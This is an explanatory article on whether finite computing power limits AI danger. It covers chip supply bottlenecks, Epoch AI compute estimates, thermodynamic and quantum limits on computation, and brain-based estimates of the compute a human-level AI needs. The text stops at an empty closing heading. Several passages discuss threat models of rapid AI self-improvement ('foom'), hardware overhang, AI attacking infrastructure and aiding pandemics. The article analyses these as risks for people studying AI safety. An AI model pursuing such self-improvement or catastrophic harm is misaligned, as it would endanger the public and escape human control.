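# Does finite computing power put a ceiling on the dangers of artificial intelligence?

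## What does it mean to say that finite computing power limits the danger?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from chips, which factories cut from silicon discs called wafers. Factories can make only a limited number of wafers a year, so the world's compute is finite. Some writers conclude that this limits how dangerous AI can become, or at least how quickly. Others answer that the chip industry already makes enough chips, or soon will, for an AI system that could do catastrophic harm. The dispute has taken place mostly on blogs and internet forums, with a few papers, and the people in it often mean different things by "limit".

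### What compute is and how people count it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the material a system learns from. Algorithms are the procedures, including the system's design and training method. Compute is the processing power that carries out those procedures.

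Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the weights. The computation this requires, called training compute, grows with the size of the network, the amount of data and the number of passes over it. Once the developer deploys the finished model, each answer it produces requires some further computation, called inference compute. One answer takes far less compute than the training run, but many copies of a model can run at once, so the total can still be large. The distinction matters for danger because someone who downloads or steals a finished model needs compute only to run it.

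Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations done per second. Writers often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" look alike. Nvidia's H100, a data centre processor, has a rated speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. A thousand of them running at full rated speed for 100 days would do about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips with the same rated speed as one H100, so a chip rated twice as fast counts as two.

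However, a chip's rated speed overstates its performance in practice. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for making models cheaper to run, points out in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that designers can easily give a chip enormous arithmetic speed, only for its memory to be unable to supply data fast enough to keep up. H100-equivalents are therefore useful for rough totals but don't reliably predict how a particular machine will perform.

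A fixed stock of chips can perform only so many operations per second (FLOP/s), but the total number of operations it has performed (FLOP) keeps growing for as long as it runs. Finite compute therefore limits total FLOP only if there is a deadline or the chips eventually wear out.

### The ceiling argument

Set out in steps, the argument from finite compute to limited danger runs as follows.

1. What an AI system can do depends on the compute that goes into training and running it.
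2. Compute comes from chips, and chips come from wafers.
3. The world can make only a limited number of wafers.
4. So what any AI system can do has a limit.
5. How much harm an AI system can cause depends on what it can do.
6. So the harm has a limit too.

Few people say outright that finite computing power limits the danger of AI. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* comes close. Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and admits to little experience with AI alignment, expects AI to run into limits of compute, algorithms and data "quite soon", and concludes that the risk is lower and that there is more time to adapt.

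Dettmers reaches a stronger conclusion from physics and cost. He argues that computation uses most of its resources to move data, and that the amount needed rises steeply with distance across the chip. He says graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) peaked in performance for their cost around 2018, and that later gains came from features a designer can add only once, such as arithmetic at lower precision. Each further step of AI progress takes exponentially more resources. Exponential improvement in chips used to offset this growth, but he argues that it no longer does, and in December 2025 he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years". He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a human can, will not happen, and that runaway self-improvement is a fantasy.

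Premise 1 holds only while the algorithms stay the same. Sastry and colleagues, who propose governing AI through compute, say that compute alone does not determine capability. They point to specialised systems that do impressive things with far less compute than the leading general models use, and they list small, narrow models with dangerous capabilities as a problem for any policy that works through compute. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improved on earlier work because of a new idea, with about the same amount of data and compute.

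The step from 3 to 4 also makes an unstated shift from the whole world's supply of compute to a single system. The world total limits one system only if that system needs a large share of it. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, another forum post, argues that if total compute stays scarce, buyers with the most valuable uses will pay enough to get all they need. A chip shortage could price out many cheap chatbots without affecting the most ambitious training run.

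Even if every premise is sound and step 6 is therefore true, it is nearly useless, because it doesn't specify how high the limit is. The world's uranium is also finite, but that is no reason to worry less about nuclear war. Dettmers himself argues that human intelligence is already at a physical limit, because a mother could not supply enough energy for a child with a bigger brain. If he is right, humans built the hydrogen bomb despite a hard limit on their intelligence.

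His definition of AGI raises a similar difficulty. It includes physical work, so an AI that cannot stitch a sleeve to a T-shirt does not count as AGI, though it might still be able to break into a power company's network. He argues mostly that AGI will not happen, which is a separate claim from saying that dangerous AI will not happen.

### The reply

In its loose form, the reply says that any finite amount of compute is enough for dangerous AI. Taken literally, this is false, since the chip in a pocket calculator also provides a finite amount of compute. Even the boldest claims about small hardware run up against some minimum requirement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone, once suggested that a superintelligence could probably fit a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. One objection is that handling every pixel of a live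 video feed would alone take more operations than the 286 can perform.

The version worth defending is narrower.

1. Each kind of serious harm has a danger threshold, the least compute with which it becomes possible, after allowing for the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. For at least some catastrophic harms, every total that the chip industry will plausibly deliver lies above the threshold.
3. So the finiteness of compute will not prevent those harms.

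The argument depends mainly on premise 2, a factual claim that needs numerical support. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI at human speed with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives an 85% probability that a PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. If he is right, no plausible shortage of wafers would limit the danger, since people already own large numbers of high-end gaming PCs.

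Byrnes's estimate covers running the AI, not training it, and assumes that somebody has found the right algorithm and spent a few years making it efficient. Nobody has that algorithm, and Byrnes is confident that it will take important new ideas. He argues that hardware will not be what stops us, but leaves open how long those ideas will take.

Another reply draws on the example of the brain. A commenter on the post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* disputed its figure for the minimum energy that physics requires for computation, then argued that the figure hardly mattered because nature trains a genius on at most 3 megawatt-hours, at a cost of no more than $30. The energy figure is about right, since a brain drawing 20 watts for twenty years uses 3.5 megawatt-hours. The cost is too low, since that much electricity would cost several hundred dollars at ordinary household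 rates, but the argument still holds. Brains are physical objects that run on little energy, so physics does not forbid human-level intelligence that does the same. This does not show that engineers can match the brain. The 3 megawatt-hours also leave out evolution, which took a very long time to produce a brain that can learn on so little energy.

### Comparing compute with a threshold

Both arguments turn on the same comparison. On one side stands effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. On the other stands the danger threshold for a particular harm. A ceiling protects against that harm only if

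*maximum physical compute × maximum algorithmic efficiency < danger threshold.*

To use invented numbers, suppose that training a model able to cause some disaster would take 10^30 FLOP with today's algorithms, and that the chips available to any one developer can supply 10^28. The developer is a hundredfold short. If researchers then find methods that need a hundredth of the compute for the same result, the protection is gone, even though no one has made more chips. Efficiency gains of this general kind happen all the time. Developers can also get somewhat more out of the chips they already have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presents the view of Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level chip software, that developers vastly underuse their chips and that better joint design of software and hardware could improve performance by another order of magnitude. The company sells AI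 computing, so it has an interest in the answer, but engineers can at least measure underuse.

The comparison has to be made in FLOP for training and in FLOP/s for running. Some harms also need many copies. If a scenario calls for ten billion human-equivalents (a human-equivalent being the amount of running AI that does one person's work), and each takes ten H100s, it needs a hundred billion chips. That is far more than the industry has ever built, so a ceiling would provide real protection against that scenario. At the other extreme, a scenario might need only one copy of one model.

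One objection to a fixed threshold is that bigger computers will always run smarter AI, so what matters is whether responsible organisations stay ahead of reckless ones. Byrnes replies that organisations with powerful AI may not use it to protect everyone else, much as capable governments have failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. In that case, whether an AI can start a pandemic depends mainly on its absolute ability. This seems right, though defences also move the threshold. If vaccines can be produced quickly, for example, an attacker needs a more capable AI to do the same harm.

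The burden of proof is heavier for anyone who relies on the ceiling. For every harm they want to rule out, they have to put an upper bound on algorithmic efficiency, including that of methods nobody has invented yet. Someone defending the reply has to show only that the threshold for one catastrophic harm can be reached. An estimate like Byrnes's is at best suggestive evidence of that, because it concerns an algorithm that does not exist.

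### Limits from physics, from industry and from policy

Physical limits are the firmest and, as far as anyone can tell, the furthest away. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could become about three million times more energy-efficient before they reach the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for erasing information, and that reversible computing, which avoids erasure, might go further. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues, however, that Yudkowsky's assumptions about hardware and software are mostly wrong, and that without them an AI has little or no room to improve itself recursively. Even if an AI were no more efficient than a brain, many copies of it could run, so a limit on efficiency doesn't by itself limit the total amount of computation.

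Industrial limits come from factories, machine tools, electricity and money. They bind much sooner than physical limits, and investment usually raises them. Much confusion comes from treating slow factory construction or high costs as proof that something can never happen, when they show only that it will be late or expensive. Dettmers, for example, writes "never", but much of his evidence concerns cost.

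Policy limits are those that governments or companies impose on purpose. Sastry and colleagues explain that compute suits such limits because chips are physical objects that a few suppliers make, so a government can keep them from a buyer far more easily than it can withhold an algorithm. Only policy limits can be deliberately set below a danger threshold, since physics and the chip market limit compute regardless of what is dangerous.

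### A lower ceiling or a later date

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* concludes that the limits it describes mean less risk and more time, but these conclusions need different evidence. Risk is lower in the long run only if growth stops below the danger threshold, while slower growth is enough to give more time. If effective compute has to grow a thousandfold to reach the threshold, that takes about five years when it quadruples each year and about seventeen when it grows by half each year. It reaches the threshold in both cases, though the extra twelve years could be very valuable to people working on defences.

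Slower chip production delays the danger only if a shortage of chips is what holds it back. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes an older scenario, associated with Yudkowsky, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months on very little compute, a "brain in a box in a basement". In that scenario, the danger depends on someone discovering a new idea. Until they do, factories keep adding to the stock of chips that could run it. This stock is called a hardware overhang, and it means that superintelligence can arrive very suddenly after a long delay.

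## How much computing power can chip factories and physics supply?

The size of a hardware overhang depends on how many AI chips the world has made, and a shortage at one step of the chip supply chain holds up all the others. The scarcest step was packaging in late 2024 and memory by late 2025. The ceiling argument starts from wafers, which were not the scarcest step at either time.

### From wafer to working chip

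The silicon for a wafer has to be very pure. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, producers grow the silicon in furnaces, then slice, polish and clean it, because flaws in the wafer cause defects in the chips. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemical processes then etch the pattern into the wafer or lay down material along it. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print with it.

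The factories are almost as concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has about 90% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips.

A lithography machine exposes the wafer one rectangle at a time, and each rectangle normally measures at most 26 by 33 mm. This limits the size of a die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The H100's die has an area of 814 square mm and nearly fills the rectangle. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, gets around the limit by joining two dies in one package.

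Large dies also waste more of the wafer. More of the disc's edge goes unused, and each die is more likely to contain a fatal defect. If defects fall at random with an average density *D*, the fraction of dies of area *A* that escape them is

*yield = e^(−D × A)*

With one fatal defect for every 20 square centimetres, about two-thirds of H100-sized dies would work. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 50–85% for advanced processes. Designers increase the share that work by including spare parts. The main version of the H100 uses only 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die, so a flaw in one of the other twelve does no harm.

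A working die still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the die to feed it data quickly. TSMC mounts the die and the memory on a shared base using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). If this packaging step fails, the manufacturer has to throw away both the die and the memory.

### How many H100s one wafer makes

Epoch AI converts chips into wafers with the formula

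*wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)*

The same formula gives the number of H100s that come from one wafer. After a 3 mm margin round the edge, a 300 mm wafer has about 67,900 square millimetres of usable area. Dividing by 814 gives 83 dies, but rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle, and a standard correction for the incomplete ones at the edge removes about 23. That leaves 60. Suppose that two-thirds of these work and that 97% of the working dies survive packaging. Then

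*60 × 0.67 × 0.97 ≈ 39*

One wafer therefore makes about 40 H100s, or between 28 and 50 depending on where yields fall within Epoch's ranges.

Epoch AI also calculates how many advanced wafers the world produced from TSMC's revenue and estimated wafer prices. Its quarterly figures for 2025 add up to about 3.8 million wafers in the 3 nm and 5 nm classes, the two most advanced that AI chips use. If all those wafers had gone to H100s, with enough memory and packaging, the year's output would have been about 150 million H100s.

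AI chips used a small part of this capacity. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, had used about 12% of advanced wafer production in 2025. It later estimated about 10%, assuming a different delay between making a wafer and selling the chip. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four together.

AI companies can also easily afford to outbid other buyers. A 5 nm wafer costs roughly $17,500, so the silicon in an H100 costs about $450. Nvidia has sold the finished chips for around $25,000 each, judging by revenue and sales figures from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported by Epoch AI. If wafer prices tripled, Nvidia could cover the increase by raising the price of an H100 by only a few per cent. So the world could make up to ten times as many AI processors without building another chip factory, at the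 expense of phones and other products, but it could not package them all or supply them all with memory.

### Memory, packaging and the wait for new factories

Packaging was the tightest step in the winter of 2024–25. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded this capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later, and the designers' share fell to around 85%.

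By contrast, the same four companies' share of the world's HBM purchases by value rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. One reason is that newer chips carry much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, while the original H100 had 80. American restrictions on selling HBM to China also left more of it for American designers.

Memory is probably still the main bottleneck in 2026, though the evidence is less direct because Epoch AI's quarterly estimates stop at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Scarcity could explain this, but so could putting more memory in each chip. Epoch AI also cites industry forecasts that packaging capacity will reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would be another large increase. In November 2026, Epoch AI's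 *What you need to know about AI chips* reported that demand for chips still exceeded supply.

How long a shortage lasts depends on what companies have to build to end it. TSMC raised its packaging capacity by about 70% in one year. A new fab takes longer and often costs billions of dollars, according to the magazine Prospect. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, so three to four years is a reasonable estimate of how long an experienced company with plenty of money needs to build a fab. The chips then take months to make. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks between the completion of a processor wafer and the sale of the chip, and fabricating the wafer takes many weeks before that. Supply is therefore fairly hard to increase within one year and much easier to increase over ten.

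### The present stock and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Together the chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power consumption of New York City. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 15 million H100s can perform 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If they all ran at full rated speed without a break, which real chips never do, they would perform about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year.

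Chip companies rarely publish complete sales figures, so Epoch AI has to infer them. For Nvidia, it starts with the company's revenue from AI computing, divides it among chip models using comments in earnings reports, and divides each amount by an estimated price. These estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, both excluding China. Epoch estimates 4.3 million and 2.5 million. For Google's chips, called TPUs, Epoch bases its estimate largely on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them.

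In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the total, most 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold either side of the central estimate, and Epoch is least confident in its figures for Amazon. Epoch compares chips by their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, though in most cases 16-bit would give similar ratios. The total includes retired chips and chips not yet installed. It excludes gaming processors, so if Byrnes is right about what a gaming PC could run, the relevant stock of chips is much larger than Epoch's total.

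Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's work, gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In a newer entry, dated 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports slower growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months.

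The 3.3 figure is the growth of the whole stock, while the 2.5 figure is the growth of new additions to it. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, so its growth should slow towards 2.5-fold unless sales speed up again. Epoch AI says that additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for chips. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not contributed to the company's reported sales by July 2026.

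Some of the growth in computing power comes from faster chips rather than more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that the shipments' combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia sold about 71,000 A100s, its leading AI chip at the time, in the second quarter of 2022.

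Rated speed also leaves out improvements in memory and in communication between chips. Epoch AI, whose measure accounts for both, finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. For harms that depend on running many copies of a model, growth in H100-equivalents may therefore understate how quickly capacity is rising.

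Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If it ended the year at 15 million H100-equivalents, about 10 million of them were new. The wafer calculation gives a similar answer, since 10% of 3.8 million wafers, at 40 H100s each, would make 15 million. The true number should be lower, because some chips are slow for the amount of silicon they use and others never reached a customer. Nvidia, for example, ended 2025 with roughly 700,000 unsold H200s. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the stock will reach about 40 million by the end of the year.

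Each developer controls only a fraction of this computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Its central estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6 million.

Even so, one developer's share allows a very large training run. The largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers and devoted all its chips to training for 100 days, at 40% of their rated speed, it could have performed 6 × 10^27 FLOP, twelve times as much.

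The world's total computing power could still limit a single model if training runs keep growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, twice the current growth rate of new chips. Grok 4 used about a thousandth of the computing that the world's January 2026 stock of chips could do in a year at full speed. If training runs gain on the stock by a factor of two every year, then in about a decade a single run will need all the world's chips for a full year, so the growth of training runs will have to slow before then.

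### A bound for 2034

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that the supply of skilled workers is the bottleneck for AI chip manufacturing over the next decade. They therefore think manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to bring the world's cumulative compute above 10^36 FLOP by 2034. They conclude that this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) less likely, though they also consider a large expansion of production plausible.

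Skilled labour is a plausible bottleneck because spending more money can't quickly produce more of it. A new fab needs engineers who can run an extremely delicate process, and they learn much of this through years of work in existing fabs, which can't spare many of their own people to teach. Makers of lithography machines and memory need specialists too, so a rapid expansion would strain them and the fabs at the same time.

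However, the bound offers very little protection against dangerous AI. It allows two billion training runs the size of Grok 4's, and current growth leads to far less computing than that. If the January 2026 stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and every chip runs constantly at full speed, the world will perform about 2 × 10^33 FLOP by the end of 2034, 500 times less than the bound. Growth of 3.3-fold a year gives about 2 × 10^34, 50 times less than the bound. Even the lower total is enough for four million runs like Grok 4's.

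Electricity may limit growth much sooner. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 57 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2034. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI says that a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips alone. 57 billion H100s would therefore need about 80 terawatts, more than twenty times the world's average electricity generation today. Chips will become more efficient, but sustaining this pace would require an enormous improvement, so growth will probably slow well before 2034.

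The shortage of skilled workers could also ease if AI systems learn to do the work of process engineers or to train new ones faster. This would take time, since someone would still have to build the factories and machines. But forecasts based on human skills are least reliable in scenarios where AI has begun to replace those skills, and these are among the scenarios that worry people most.

### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

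The best-known physical limit on computing comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who argued in 1961 that erasing information always produces heat.

To see why, imagine a box that contains a single gas molecule. The molecule's position stores one bit: 0 if it is in the left half of the box and 1 if it is in the right. To erase the bit is to leave the molecule on the left regardless of where it started. One way to do this is to let the molecule move freely through the whole box and then slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. A gas of one molecule has pressure *kT/V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature and *V* is the volume. Halving the volume at constant temperature takes work equal to

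*W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2*

The molecule has the same energy at the end as at the start, so all this work leaves the box as heat.

Even a better machine would have to give off heat when it erases a bit. Erasure takes the bit from two equally likely states, with an entropy of *k* ln 2, to a single possible state with no entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2, which means absorbing at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

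Colder chips would have a lower minimum energy use, but a refrigerator would have to pump their heat into the warm surroundings. Even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy that the lower temperature saved.

An H100 that draws 700 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s uses 7 × 10^−13 joules per FLOP, about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Because each FLOP erases many bits, this ratio overstates how far the chip is from the physical limit.

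Chips do arithmetic with logic gates, most of which turn two input bits into one output bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of the other three combinations, so information about the inputs is lost. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers in the usual format takes 121 AND gates to multiply the individual digits, and several hundred more gates to add the results and round the sum. The circuit overwrites all these intermediate values when the next pair of numbers arrives.

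If a FLOP erases about 1,000 bits in this way, its minimum energy is 3 × 10^−18 joules, and the H100 uses about 240,000 times that. A better circuit could recover most of the intermediate values without erasing them. It would still turn two 16-bit numbers into one, so it would lose about 16 bits unless it kept a record of the inputs. The H100 uses about 15 million times the minimum energy for erasing 16 bits. Forethought's estimate of the possible improvement, about three million-fold, falls between these two figures.

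### Where silicon runs out

Ordinary silicon transistors will stop improving long before they reach Landauer's limit. One reason is that heat can randomly flip a bit. The chance of this falls roughly as *e^(−E/kT)*, where *E* is the energy that separates a 0 from a 1. An H100 has 80 billion transistors that can switch more than a billion times a second, which gives about 10^20 chances for an error every second. To keep errors below one a day, *E* has to be about 58 *kT*, more than 80 times Landauer's minimum.

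Voltage is another obstacle. The energy a transistor uses to switch depends on the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage saves a lot of power. But the transistor still needs enough voltage to switch between on and off. At room temperature, reducing the leakage through a conventional transistor by a factor of ten takes at least 60 millivolts, so reducing it 100,000-fold takes at least 0.3 volts. Getting a strong current when the transistor is on takes more. Leading chips already run at around 0.7 volts, so halving that would be difficult and would reduce switching energy only by a factor of four.

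Transistors can't shrink much further either. Neighbouring silicon atoms are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, and once the controlling part of a transistor is only a few nanometres long, electrons leak through it by quantum tunnelling. The controlling parts in current chips are several times longer than that. Names such as "3 nm" are labels for generations of technology, not measurements of these parts.

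The energy needed to send data through wires may be the hardest problem. Charging a millimetre of wire on a chip to 0.7 volts takes about 10^−13 joules, so sending a 16-bit number that far can take more energy than an H100 uses on an average FLOP. This supports Dettmers's claim that computing is expensive because data has to be moved. Designers can save energy by reusing each number many times close to where it is stored, and they can shorten the wires by stacking chips. Both methods have a limit, but it depends on engineering and on what the chip is computing, so no law of physics gives it an exact value.

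These obstacles are good evidence that shrinking silicon transistors will not make chips a million times more efficient, though a company can still buy more chips when better ones are not available.

### The limits of any possible computer

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a computer could be if engineering were no obstacle at all. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) he considers a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly any system can change from one distinguishable state to another. If the system has energy *E*, the maximum rate is

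*2E / πħ changes per second*

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. By Einstein's equation *E = mc²*, a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules. The formula then gives about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd also calculates that the device could store about 10^31 bits.

A computer at Lloyd's limit would have to turn all its matter into energy and control the result at around a billion degrees. Nobody knows how to build one. The operations Lloyd counts are also much simpler than a FLOP. Even so, a one-kilogram computer at the limit would perform more than 10^28 times as many operations per second as the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026.

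Landauer's limit is closer, at least for computers that erase bits in the ordinary way, and we can estimate when growth would reach it. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, 17 million times the power rating of that stock. If chips used all of it and also became 240,000 times more efficient than an H100, the world would have about four trillion times as much compute as in January 2026, which is 42 doublings.

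Physical limits are probably too distant to matter this century, though that depends on how fast computing power grows. If it doubled every two years, 42 doublings would take 84 years and end around 2110. If it kept doubling every nine months, as new capacity does now, they would take only about 31 years, but nobody can keep building factories and power stations at that speed until they cover the planet.

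## How much does a human-level AI need, and how many could the world's chips run?

Long before computing reaches its physical limits, the world may have enough chips to run a human-level AI, or millions of them. The number depends on how much computing each one needs, and the main estimates of that differ by a factor of ten million. The AI chips that existed in January 2026 could run about 150 million human-level AIs by the lowest estimate and 15 by the highest.

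### Why the brain counts as evidence

Nobody has built an AI that can do everything a person can, so nobody can measure how much computing one needs. The only example of human-level intelligence is the human brain, which runs on 20 watts and has around 10^14 synapses, the connections that carry signals between nerve cells. If engineers understood the brain's methods and could run them on chips as efficiently as nerve cells do, a human-level AI would need no more computing than a brain performs.

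Neither condition holds today. Engineers don't know the brain's methods, and chips and nerve cells are good at different things. Nerve signals are slow, and Byrnes suspects that the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, is mostly a workaround for this. A chip would not need one. But a chip has to fetch data from separate memory, while a brain stores its memories where it does its calculations.

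Estimates based on the brain normally cover running a finished mind, not training it.

### Counting the brain's signals

Joe Carlsmith produced the best-known estimate in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. His main method is to count signals. Nerve cells communicate by firing electrical pulses called spikes, and each spike passes through many synapses. Carlsmith allows for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each of which passes on between one spike every ten seconds and one spike a second. He then allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike at each synapse:

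*10^13 to 10^15 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s*

Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. That is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

Byrnes thinks 10^14 FLOP/s is a generous upper bound on what a human-level AI needs. He takes the lower figure for synapses, because the higher one comes from counting every nerve cell as one of the big, heavily connected cells of the cortex. He also allows only one FLOP per signal. On one theory of how cortical cells work, they mostly check whether certain inputs arrive together or whether any of several inputs arrives, and a chip can do that with operations much simpler than multiplication.

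Byrnes would cut the result much further, perhaps by a factor of 100, though he admits he has no calculation behind that number. He argues that imitating a machine takes far more computation than doing the machine's job. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but would take vastly longer to get the same answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Another of his examples is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 MHz. Imitating the console perfectly strains a modern PC running at 3 GHz, a thousand times as fast, even though PCs running at 25 MHz could play the same games well enough.

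Nvidia's RTX 4090, the gaming card that Byrnes has in mind, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If he is right, one card has more than enough arithmetic speed for a human-level mind. His examples are good reasons to expect an efficient program to need less computation than a detailed simulation, but they can't show how much less, because nobody has the program.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, disagrees with Byrnes about what happens at each synapse. He allows about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He treats each small compartment of a nerve cell as having about ten properties that affect one another and change about 100 times a second. He thinks these slow internal changes matter mainly for learning and memory, so his figure would be much lower for a brain that only used what it already knew.

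Byrnes agrees that a real human-level AI would have to keep learning while it works. But he guesses that fewer than 1% of the brain's signals are related to learning, and that a compact summary of the AI's beliefs would be enough the rest of the time.

### Memory, data movement and sparse circuits

A gaming card whose rated speed is high enough for a human-level AI might still have too little memory to run one. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read about 10^12 bytes from it per second. If an AI stored one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, it would need 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times what the card holds. Reading all of it once a second would take the combined memory speed of 100 cards.

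An engineer who designs AI hardware made a similar calculation in reply to Byrnes. He estimated that one brain would need 68 terabytes of memory and about 960 data centre chips, and that the whole machine would cost perhaps $50 million. He called this easily affordable for the leading AI companies.

Byrnes replies that a brain has far more synapses than facts. He estimates that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in language models, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that this knowledge would compress to about a gigabyte. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, which an RTX 4090 can read 100 times a second. The brain may need so many synapses because each one both stores information and calculates with it, so a fact used in a thousand calculations needs about a thousand synapses. The visual cortex, for example, has to learn to detect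 edges separately in each part of the field of view, while a computer program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

He later raised his figure from 10 to 100 gigabytes and said this made little difference to his conclusion. But 100 gigabytes won't fit in the memory of a single gaming card. Several cards together or a couple of H100s could hold it.

Some of Byrnes's critics argue that the brain's apparently wasteful storage helps it learn from few examples. Language models fit more general knowledge than any person has into a few hundred gigabytes, which supports Byrnes on storage. They are weaker evidence about learning, because they need far more examples than people do.

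Another objection is that a graphics processor reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large, dense grids of numbers. The brain's wiring is sparse, meaning most nerve cells don't connect to most others, so a dense grid representing it would be mostly zeros, which the chip would still multiply. With ten grid entries for every real synapse and 100 updates a second, this would take 10^17 FLOP/s. That would be a serious problem for a program that copied the brain's wiring, but a program that reached the same results by other means could avoid it.

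Dalrymple's estimate and the objection from sparse wiring both lead to about 10^17 FLOP/s, or 100 H100s per mind. In 2023, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. These figures are reasonable pessimistic estimates, but they are still a thousand times lower than those that would make chips a severe obstacle.

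### How close is the brain to perfect efficiency?

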